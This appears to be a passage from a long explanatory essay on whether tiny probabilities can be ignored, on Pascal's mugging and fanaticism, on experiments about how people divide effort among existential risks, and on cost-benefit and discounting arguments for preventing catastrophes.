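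Small risks also add up, as with a lifetime of car trips without a seat belt. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Under Buffon's limit, a pedestrian could ignore that risk at every crossing, even though it adds up to about 18% over 70 years of one such crossing a day.

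Small risks can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a shot into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose the crowd has 80,000 people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit. If each person's risk counts as zero, the shot is good for everybody, even though there is an 80% chance that it will hit someone.

### Kosonen's repairs

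Kosonen examines several ways to improve the rule. One is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome, which would stop people from dividing outcomes too finely. The 100 pathogens would then count as one danger, since each would cause extinction. This doesn't help with the game Pruss describes, where every prize is different. A player could lower the limit until some prizes counted, but if the prize could be any value on a continuous scale, each exact value would have a probability of zero and no limit would be low enough.

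The simplest rule also makes people indifferent between nothing and a free, very small chance of $1 million. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would fix this, but Kosonen shows that the revised rule still goes wrong. His example uses an unrealistically high limit of 3% to keep the numbers simple. The table gives the payments from two options in four possible situations.

| Option | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
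|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B never pays less than A and sometimes pays $90 more. But the $100 prize has only a 1% chance under A and a 2% chance under B, so the rule excludes it from both. Scaling up the remaining probabilities to total 100% gives A a 50/99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B a 49/98 chance, worth exactly $5. The rule therefore favors A, and adding a tie-breaker would not change that because the two values differ.

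People could ignore unlikely situations instead of unlikely prizes. They would then ignore both middle columns of the table and choose B by a tiebreaker. But this version can make their preferences circular. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and people ignore any situation with a probability below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1.

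A beats B because the 2% chance of $1,000 counts, and B beats C because the 1% chance is ignored. But A and C differ in one way on a 2 and in another on 3 to 100, which splits A's winning numbers into two separate 1% situations. Both are ignored, and C beats A because it pays $1 the rest of the time, so a person offered all three has no best choice.

The most promising repair is tail discounting, in which people rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice at each end, except to break ties. This avoids the mistakes in the table and the circle of preferences, but it can lead people to pay for something they could have had for free.

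Suppose the slices are 1% each. Somebody holds a ticket that pays $1 with 98% probability and otherwise leads to a coin toss that wins them $1 or loses them $1 million. The overall chance of the huge loss is 1%, so they ignore it and value the ticket at $1. But if they reached the coin toss, they would face a 50% chance of losing $1 million and would gladly swap the toss for a certain $0. With that future swap included, the ticket becomes a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of $0, which they now value at about 99 cents. They would therefore pay a fraction of a cent to stop themselves from making the swap, even though they could decline it for free.

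Kosonen concludes that such problems undermine ignoring small probabilities as a theory of rational choice. The fault in the ticket example seems serious even without the fee, because the rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as harmless when the only compensation is an extra 1% chance of gaining $1.

### The mugger's offer

Refusing to ignore any probability, however small, can also cause problems. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Suppose you think there is a 1 in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is then 1,000 happy days, which is well worth the money, and he can promise more if you still hesitate.

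You could resist the stranger's offer by believing larger promises less. If your confidence halved every time he doubled the offer, the expected benefit would never grow. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger who gives no evidence, but your confidence may not always fall fast enough.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends ignoring small probabilities on the grounds that people are unsure what those probabilities are. The 1 in a quadrillion given to the mugger's story is unreliable, since no known process produces magic days. But when someone averages over competing theories, as with the sceptical and concerned forecasts of AI risk, the result is zero only if every theory gives zero. So uncertainty is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't prove that the estimate should be zero.

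Someone who uses tail discounting can refuse most muggers, but Kosonen notes an exception. If they already think they have a reasonable chance of going to heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days isn't an extreme outcome for them. They can't ignore the mugger's offer as a tail outcome, so they may have to pay.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected value. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and you die that night.

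Each trade looked like a bargain, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** however good a certain benefit is, an arbitrarily tiny chance of some larger finite benefit is better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a benefit, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
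- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the benefit can always compensate for a slight fall in probability. A chain of such trades can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above the first, which makes it reckless. The same choice between timidity and recklessness arises for bad outcomes, where a reckless person would accept years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more.

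Tail discounting is timid, and so is the more common view that there is an upper limit to how good things can get. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to that limit. You toss a coin and get those years on heads, or an hour of misery on tails. You could increase the prize for heads from 10^10 to 10^80 happy years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails, but you might have to refuse because the added years would bring so little extra value. The limit also implies that ending extreme poverty on Earth would have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies.

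Reckless theories have trouble with games like Bernoulli's. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some plausible assumptions, these theories imply that some gamble is better than every prize it offers. Whatever someone won, they would rather return it and play again. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas defend none of the three features, and giving up transitivity would bring back the circular preferences that undermined one of the repairs.

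### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness, is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain. Wilkinson accepts this view. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and giving it to research that might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

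He admits that this sounds absurd but doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. His doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to the intuition that each of the devil's trades is worth taking, since nobody can picture 10^49,999 happy years.

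His most original argument starts by supposing that fanaticism is false. In that case, there must be some certain benefit, say saving one life, and some chance so small that taking it is no better than the certain benefit, however many lives it might save. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that chance is 1%. The argument has four steps.

1. Some things happened long ago and nobody can change them, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If you knew exactly how good those lives were, adding the same fixed amount to both options shouldn't change which is better. So the gamble would still be no better than saving one life.

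2. In fact, you don't know how good those lives were, and your uncertainty could cover a huge range. Pick any target for the total value of the world, past and future. Saving one life makes the difference only if the past falls short of the target by one life or less. The gamble gives you a 1% chance of reaching the target however far short the past falls, provided the prize is big enough. If there is a 50% chance that the past falls short, but only a 0.01% chance that it does so by one life or less, the gamble adds 0.5 percentage points to your chance of reaching the target and the certain benefit adds 0.01.

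3. For some very spread-out kinds of uncertainty, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching *every* target, and a better chance of reaching some. An option with that advantage is better, according to a widely accepted principle called stochastic dominance. So while you are uncertain about the Indus Valley, you must prefer the gamble.

4. But from the first step, you know that after studying the Indus Valley you would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever you discovered. It seems irrational to hold a preference that you know any answer would overturn. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism.

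The argument depends on an unusual kind of uncertainty, with a substantial chance of extremely good or bad surprises. Wilkinson grants that people may know enough about ancient history to rule this out, but he cites Christian Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is of this kind, at least for gambles with a chance of 1 in a billion or more.

The principles that make fanaticism look attractive also conflict with one another. One of them, separability, holds that events you can't affect should make no difference to which of your options is better. Kosonen explains that separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance in some cases where distant events are correlated with the results of your choice. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this "very bad news for Separability". If every theory must sometimes let distant events matter,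 then doing so is a less serious problem for theories that reject fanaticism. But Kosonen adds that ignoring small probabilities can violate separability even without any correlation, so the objection still counts somewhat more against that approach.

The argument for fanaticism is too strong to dismiss as absurd. But a person can find each step plausible and still be more confident that they should buy the bednets than that all the argument's principles are true.

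### Are existential risks that improbable?

Most estimates of existential risk are far higher than the probabilities in these puzzles. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 260 from AI and about 1 in 23,000 from natural causes. Under Monton's rule, we would still count a risk tens of billions of times smaller than the natural one. Under Buffon's, we would ignore the natural risk. We would also ignore the risk from AI if we spread the estimate evenly over the years, since that comes to only about 1 in 20,000 a year. A rule is no use for deciding what to do about a danger if the result depends on whether we state the risk per century or per year.

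Gregory Lewis argues that nobody should call a risk of at least 1 in a million a Pascal's mugging, because people routinely guard against such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, and he estimates that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Planes are still designed to fly on the remaining engine and pilots still train for the emergency, which most people think is prudent.

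The comparison with flying is imperfect. An airline regulator, like the officials who promote seat belts, is responsible for millions of trips, so a one in a million accident isn't unlikely for the regulator. His example of asteroid defence fits extinction better. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that astronomers look for such objects. He admits that people could be wrong to approve, but the reason would be that the search costs too much for the good it does, which we can judge with the *C*/*L* rule, and not simply that the probability is small.

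### Whose chance has to be large enough?

A catastrophe can be fairly likely while any one person's chance of preventing it is tiny. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.9%. The programme would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. If each dollar contributes equally, someone who gives $1,000 would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so.

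The probability of the danger and the probability that the programme makes a difference are both above Buffon's limit, but the probability that a single donor makes a difference is far below it. The donor's probability is also below the one in a million level that Gregory Lewis defends, though still well above Monton's limit. So saying that extinction isn't a remote possibility doesn't fully answer someone who doubts that their own donation matters.

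Voters are in a similar position. In an election with 10 million voters, Gregory Lewis puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at roughly 1 to 10 in 10 million, depending on how close the race is. If the better party would be worth £100 to each of 10 million people, even a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result is worth £100 to the public. Voting can therefore be a reasonable way to help others, even though a single vote will almost certainly not change the result.

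Kosonen uses an asteroid example to show what happens if everyone ignores their own chance of making a difference when it falls below a threshold. If there are 500,000 defence systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, every operator might ignore that chance. Then nobody fires and the asteroid hits, whereas if they all fire, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one system stops it.

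The natural remedy is to apply the threshold to the group's chance of success. This also affects how much weight people should give the distant future. In the working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities doesn't undermine the view that the far future matters most. But judging by the group has the awkward result that an operator with the only defence system on Earth should do nothing, while an operator with an identical system and an identical chance should fire if thousands of others can fire too. Whether an operator should act then depends on other people's options, even though those options may not affect what the operator can achieve.

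It also matters why each attempt might fail. The defence systems work as a group because each one's chance of hitting is independent of the others. If one design fault could make them all miss, half a million shots might be little better than one. Similarly, when a mugger makes his offer to a billion people, all the payments fail if magic doesn't exist, so the size of the group doesn't make the offer more credible. Work on existential risk lies somewhere in between, since research teams can try different approaches but may share a mistaken assumption.

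Even when a group is likely to succeed, each person still has to consider how much they would add. After 500,000 independent shots, the asteroid has about a 0.7% chance of getting through, so one more shot reduces the risk by only about 1 in 15 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that shot would save an expected 540 lives. An operator who ignored the reduction because it was below one in a million would be making a mistake, unless firing cost more than those lives were worth or could do comparable harm.

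## How well do people divide effort among existential risks?

Humanity has to survive every existential risk. A perfect asteroid defence would be no use if an engineered virus killed everyone first. Anyone dividing money among several risks therefore needs to know how they combine. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget and compared it with how people divide it.

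### Why survival is a product

Most losses add up. A household that loses its bicycle still has reason to protect its laptop, so it can add the two expected losses. But extinction can happen only once, and after one catastrophe has killed everybody, it makes no difference whether another would have. If two dangers are independent, meaning that surviving one doesn't change the chance of surviving the other, the chance of surviving both is the product of the two survival probabilities.

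Elga and colleagues illustrate this with bleak odds. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving a pandemic and a 40% chance of surviving a war. One project would raise the chance of surviving the pandemic to 9%, and another would raise the chance of surviving the war to 80%.

| Project | Survive the pandemic | Survive the war | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Pandemic project | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
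| War project | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |

The war project adds 40 percentage points to the chance of surviving war, while the pandemic project adds only five to the chance of surviving a pandemic. But the pandemic project increases the overall chance of survival more, by a factor of 2.25 rather than 2.

### Where the money should go

The best division depends on two numbers for each risk: *s*, the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, and *a*, the amount by which that chance would rise if the whole budget went on it. An extra pound raises the overall chance of survival in proportion to *a*/*s*, so the money should go first to the risk with the lowest *s*/*a*. Elga and colleagues call *s*/*a* "complacency", because the higher it is, the less urgent the risk.

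Spending on a risk raises *s* and therefore its ratio. Once that ratio reaches the next lowest, spending should keep the two equal, adding further risks in the same way until the money runs out. Suppose $100 million is available for three risks, and the chances of surviving them are 20% for a pandemic, 30% for a war and 60% for an asteroid. Spending it all on one risk would add 20 points for the pandemic, 20 for the war or 30 for the asteroid. Dividing each chance by its gain gives ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2, so the pandemic comes first. After $50 million its ratio reaches 1.5, and the pandemic and the war then share the other $50 million equally, leaving nothing for the asteroid.

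| Use of the $100 million | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 3.6% |
| All on the asteroid | 5.4% |
| Equal thirds | 6.8% |
| $75 million on the pandemic, $25 million on the war | 7.4% |

Choosing the project that adds the most points is a bad mistake here. Splitting the money equally is a much smaller one.

### What people did with $100 million

In the first experiment, 783 Americans played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. In each of six tasks, drawn from a set of 120, they divided an imaginary $100 million among three unnamed risks. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood, and their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. They received a flat fee regardless of how well they answered.

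People spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks ranges from zero, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when each gets a third. The best allocations had a mean entropy of 0.83, roughly that of a 68/22/10 split. People's allocations averaged 1.03, about that of a 50/30/20 split. The researchers seem to have measured the entropy of the mean allocation for each task, which may explain part of this gap. For example, if two people each put all their money on a different risk, their mean allocation is an even split between those two risks.

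People gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they didn't give enough extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people weigh baseline survival and responsiveness separately instead of taking their ratio. People gave responsiveness about 80% of the weight that the best allocations required, but gave baseline survival only about a quarter of the required weight. They also weren't just adding up percentage points, because that would have led them to put the whole budget on the most responsive risk.

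A second experiment described the same tasks in ways that might make the ratio easier to work out. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 were also told how many times larger that chance would become if they spent everything on it, which left them little arithmetic to do. Neither description improved people's allocations. Elga and colleagues report that average allocations did not differ significantly from those in the first experiment, but their *t*-test could not have found a difference, because three shares of a budget always average a third. The correlation between people's allocations and the best ones is a better guide. It fell from 0.74 in the first experiment to 0.52 with both new descriptions, so the new wording may have made the choices slightly worse. The multiplying factors also confused people. Of those who saw them, 59% failed a trial that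 checked whether they were following the task, compared with about a third under the other descriptions.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain. They didn't test this, but it sounds sensible because nobody would have to multiply anything. They also caution that their participants were members of the public and that policymakers might do better.

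### Too much attention to the weakest link

Other experiments have found nearly the opposite mistake. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied gambles that paid a bonus only if two independent requirements were both met. If one has a 20% chance and the other 40%, raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% gives the same 14% chance of winning. People preferred to improve the less likely requirement, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the bigger number.

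In one experiment, 252 people could repeatedly type "ab" to improve their odds of winning a bonus of 50 cents to a dollar. They agreed 59% of the time when typing improved the odds of meeting the less likely of two requirements, and 49% of the time when it improved the odds of meeting the likelier one, although the work and the benefit were the same. In another experiment, people were still less willing to work on the likelier requirement even though improving it was worth more.

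It isn't clear why these people gave the worst odds too much weight when Elga and colleagues' participants gave them too little. Someone choosing which of two odds to improve can easily see which is worse, whereas dividing a budget among three risks involves six numbers, and people may put a little money on everything to be safe. Inattention could also matter, since Lewis and colleagues found signs that their less attentive participants leaned towards the likelier requirement.

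Both results come from mistakes about the same multiplication, but they would lead to different errors in practice. A government that behaved like Elga and colleagues' participants would spread its money across too many dangers, while one that behaved like Lewis and colleagues' would concentrate on the most alarming danger and miss cheap improvements elsewhere. The second error may be more likely when nobody has exact figures, because managers also favoured the weaker link when Lewis and colleagues gave them a business problem that described the risks in words. Labelling plans with the overall risk might not correct this, because people still favoured the weaker link when shown the overall chance of success that each improvement would produce.

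### When every risk is small

Elga and colleagues' tasks included survival chances as low as 1%. In one example, the chances of surviving the three disasters were 2%, 9% and 43%, so humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. Few people think the real risks are that high, and multiplying the survival chances hardly matters when the risks are smaller.

If two independent risks have probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance of surviving both is

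(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) = 1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂

The last term is the chance that both catastrophes would occur, which is tiny when both risks are small. With risks of 1% and 0.1%, the chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.901%. Subtracting the sum of the risks from 100% gives almost the same figure, 98.9%.

If a project could cut either risk by 0.05 percentage points, cutting the 1% risk would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.04995 points, and cutting the 0.1% risk would raise it by 0.0495 points. The first gain is less than 1% larger than the second, so the choice should depend on how much risk reduction each pound buys. If £100 million would take 0.05 points off the 0.1% risk but only 0.02 points off the 1% risk, it should go to the smaller risk, even though that catastrophe is ten times less likely.

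The size of a risk can still matter because a larger risk leaves more to remove. If the same money would halve either a 1% risk or a 0.1% risk, it would cut the first by 0.5 percentage points but the second by only 0.05.

Elga accepted the point about small risks when a commenter raised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and noted that Ord had already made it in *The Precipice*. Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10% more than the same increase in the second. If the first chance were 80%, the increase would be worth about 24% more.

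On Ord's estimates, which are high, cutting the 10% risk from AI by one percentage point is worth about 7% more than cutting the 3.3% risk from engineered pathogens by the same amount. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what any project would achieve. But for someone who puts the risk from AI at 60%, a one-point cut in that risk is worth 2.4 times as much as a one-point cut in the risk from pathogens, because preventing a pandemic does less good if AI will probably kill everyone anyway. The multiplication therefore matters mainly to people who are very pessimistic about at least one danger.

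Two other assumptions limit the lesson. Elga and colleagues assume that each extra dollar reduces a risk by as much as the last, which they admit is usually unrealistic. In practice, the cheapest and most effective work tends to be done first, which is a good reason to spread money across risks. Some participants may have divided the budget evenly out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. The second assumption is that the risks are independent, and they may not be. For example, a nuclear war could make a laboratory leak more likely, in which case preventing the war would reduce both dangers.

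### Games that end in extinction

Dividing an imaginary budget has no real stakes, but some psychologists have built games in which players repeatedly risk losing all their future earnings. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave 157 people 100 choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1p. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Extinct players kept their earlier winnings in one version of the game and lost them in the other.

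Players who keep their winnings should play safe at first and take risks later. A risky choice earns 4.25p more than a safe one on average but has a 5% chance of losing all future earnings, so it is worth taking only when those earnings are below 85p, which happens once 44 choices remain. Someone who played this way would have about a 10% chance of surviving to the end, which is reasonable because extinction near the end loses very little money.

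Of the players who could keep their winnings, 23% survived, so on the whole they were too cautious. But many also took risks too early. Halfway through, when the best strategy was still to play safe, they chose the risky gamble about 47% of the time. *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes* (Maier, Kellen and colleagues, 2023) had described players as far too willing to take risks early on. A survival rate can hide this error because taking too much risk at the start and too little at the end partly cancel out.

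When extinction wiped out everything, players did much better. The best strategy was to take risks at the start, when there was little to lose, and become more careful as winnings built up. Players roughly followed this strategy, and 57% survived, not significantly different from the 67% expected under the best strategy. The researchers had not expected this strategy and had needed a computer to find it.

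*Decision making under extinction risk* reports three experiments with the game and finds the same mixture of good general strategies and specific errors. Some players took more risks to win back losses. Players also responded too little to how much was at stake, and tended to overlook the future earnings that extinction would prevent. If people similarly overlook the future that human extinction would prevent, they will miss most of what Parfit thought was at stake.

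### Paying to reduce the risk

In another game, from *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of extinction in each of 100 rounds. Extinction wiped out a player's whole bonus and ended their earnings. Every 2p a player spent on protection halved the risk for that round.

Suppose £1 is at stake, counting both past winnings and expected future ones. At a 10% risk, the first 2p removes five percentage points, worth 5p on average, and the next 2p removes 2.5 points, worth 2.5p. A third payment would save only 1.25p, so the player should stop. At a 5% risk, one payment is worthwhile, and at 2.5% none is. A sensible player would therefore spend 4p, 2p or nothing, depending on the starting risk, and face a 2.5% risk in every case.

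The real players spent too much against the small risks and too little against the large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. This resembles the overly even allocations that Elga and colleagues found, and here the players had their own money at stake.

These players overpaid to reduce the smallest risk they faced, whereas most players in the farming game left the rarest hazard uninsured. The overpayment doesn't fit the idea that people always neglect small risks. But the smallest risk here was 2.5%, more than ten times the probability of the rarest farming hazard, and it came up repeatedly. Someone who faced it in all 100 rounds and never paid to reduce it would have a 92% chance of going extinct. Players had good reason to take it seriously, and they might still have ignored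 a risk of 1 in 10,000. The result is better evidence that people respond too little to *differences* between risks, as prospect theory predicts, than that they generally worry too much about small ones.

### Is losing a bonus like going extinct?

Extinction in the games ends every later opportunity, which is an essential feature of real extinction. Perfors and Van Dam's players, by contrast, could lose all their points and still earn more afterwards. A player who goes extinct on round 10 loses many more future rounds than one who goes extinct on round 90, and a good strategy has to account for that. Errors in handling this trade-off could plausibly carry over to decisions about real existential risks.

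People's caution with their bonuses is a much poorer guide. The players knew the exact odds and were risking small sums on top of a guaranteed fee. Unlike people facing real human extinction, players in Maier and colleagues' game also had 20 practice rounds and could see what followed extinction. Those who went extinct had to click through the remaining rounds with a mushroom cloud in place of their piggy bank.

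The game also lacks moral stakes. Coleman and colleagues found that the pain of the people who would die was one of the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad. A player who loses a bonus harms nobody else, so a player who gambles recklessly with 80p might still be very careful with other people's lives.

Players also control their own fate, whereas protecting humanity takes cooperation. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, they gave governments an average of 5.78 on a seven-point scale and typical citizens 3.04. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a plan for a study of collective decisions, proposes comparing a game for individuals with one in which a group shares the risk. The comparison is meant to show how much risk-taking comes from failures to cooperate and how much from misunderstanding the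 risk. The study would also test whether teaching players the best strategy helps more than letting the group vote.

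## Should existential risks take priority over likelier, smaller problems?

Governments can do more than citizens to reduce the risk of extinction, but they also have hospitals, roads and pensions to pay for. To decide whether an existential risk should come first, they have to compare a measure's cost with the harm it would prevent. People who argue for giving these risks priority may count only those alive now, or also everyone who could live in the future if humanity survives.

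### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that even if future generations don't matter, the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

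The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which prevents 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million people. American agencies value such reductions by what people will pay for them. If someone would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied "value of a statistical life" is $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. At that value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the full cost now and the benefit arrives in ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

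Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. If the risk falls by 0.5 points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The larger reduction in risk multiplies the ratio of benefit to cost by five, the higher value of life by 1.7, and the lower discount rate by about 1.5.

The reduction in risk is also the least certain input. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. To support their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They put the risk for the decade at about 1.85%, based on Ord's high estimates, so the package has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to achieve that reduction. If the true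 risk were 0.05%, the package would not be worth $400 billion on the cautious figures even if it eliminated the risk.

A measure can pass this test and still not deserve priority. The package would save at least 5 million expected lives worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. That is cheap for a government that will spend $7 million to prevent a road death. But Wilkinson's example supposed that bednets could save a life for $2,000, and the real cost would have to be 40 times higher to reach $80,000. A donor who counts only living people, and counts them equally, should probably buy bednets first. However, the best measures in the package may be much cheaper than the average, and bednets would save fewer lives per dollar once the people who need them most had them.

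In his Giblin Lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh reports a similar argument about AI. The economist Charles Jones estimated how much a society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI if it gives no weight to future generations. Some versions of his model justify spending 1% of national income a year, and his main version justifies over 8%. For comparison, Jones points out that it made sense to spend about 4% of national income to limit deaths from COVID-19. His estimates depend on the probability of catastrophe and on how far spending can reduce it.

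### Counting future generations

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes room for at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

The same $400 billion package looks very different on this basis. Suppose that only one in 100 of the catastrophes it prevents would have ended humanity. The package then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 10^16 lives gives 100 billion expected lives saved, at $4 each.

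This reasoning depends almost entirely on how many people would live in the future without a catastrophe. If humanity lasted only another 1,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and 80-year lives, there would be 100 billion future lives to protect instead of 10^16. The package would then save an expected one million of them, at $400,000 each. Ord, like Bostrom, thinks that the future could contain vast numbers of people and that choices made now could decide whether they live.

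Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should take priority whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity. He suggests a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much. If each of the 100 billion expected lives were worth $7 million, the package would be worth buying even if it cost several thousand years of world output. A government that reasoned this way might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, and keep groups of people permanently sealed underground so that they could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept such policies. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost–benefit analysis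 would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments should pay for extras such as refuges only if voters want them.

The voters' refusal limits what a democracy can do, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whether future people matter. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction does no wrong to people who never come into existence. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value. Anyone who disagrees with him can still accept the argument based on the interests of people alive now.

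### Should a later harm count for less?

Even a low discount rate makes the distant future almost worthless. The table shows how much weight a harm keeps.

| Yearly discount rate | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | Less than a trillionth |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, 8 billion deaths in 1,000 years count for about as much as 380,000 today. A constant population that lasted forever would count for only about as much as 100 years of that population without discounting. If 8 billion people were alive at any time, the cost of saving a future life in the earlier calculation would rise from $4 to about $4 million. The same rate would reduce the value of a benefit that arrives within ten years by less than 10%. Discounting can therefore defeat the argument based on future generations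 while hardly affecting the argument based on people alive now.

Much of what economists call discounting is unrelated to whether later harms matter less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* builds its standard rate of 3.5% from three parts. Growing wealth accounts for 2 points, because an extra £100 does less for people who are richer. That is a good reason to discount money but not deaths, since dying young is just as bad for a rich person. Another 1 point covers catastrophic risk, such as the chance that a disaster makes a project useless. This part adjusts for probability, so an analyst who has already allowed for the chance of extinction would count it twice by including it in the discount rate too. The remaining 0.5 points are pure time preference, which gives later harms less weight simply because they come later.

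The Treasury's discounting rules may soon change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a standard rate of 3% but keeps pure time preference at 0.5%. It proposes a rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as preparing for pandemics, because these help most when society is doing worst. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years would be worth about £640,000 today at 1.5%, but £412,000 at 3%. Beyond 125 years, an explicit analysis of people's welfare would replace the fixed rate. The recommendations are not Treasury policy, but adopting them would give protection against rare disasters an official advantage over ordinary spending.

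The classic objection to pure time preference comes from Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which is about how much a nation should save. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He may have thought differently about his own life, since he had said in an after-dinner talk some years earlier that the present is no less valuable because the future will be blank. According to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

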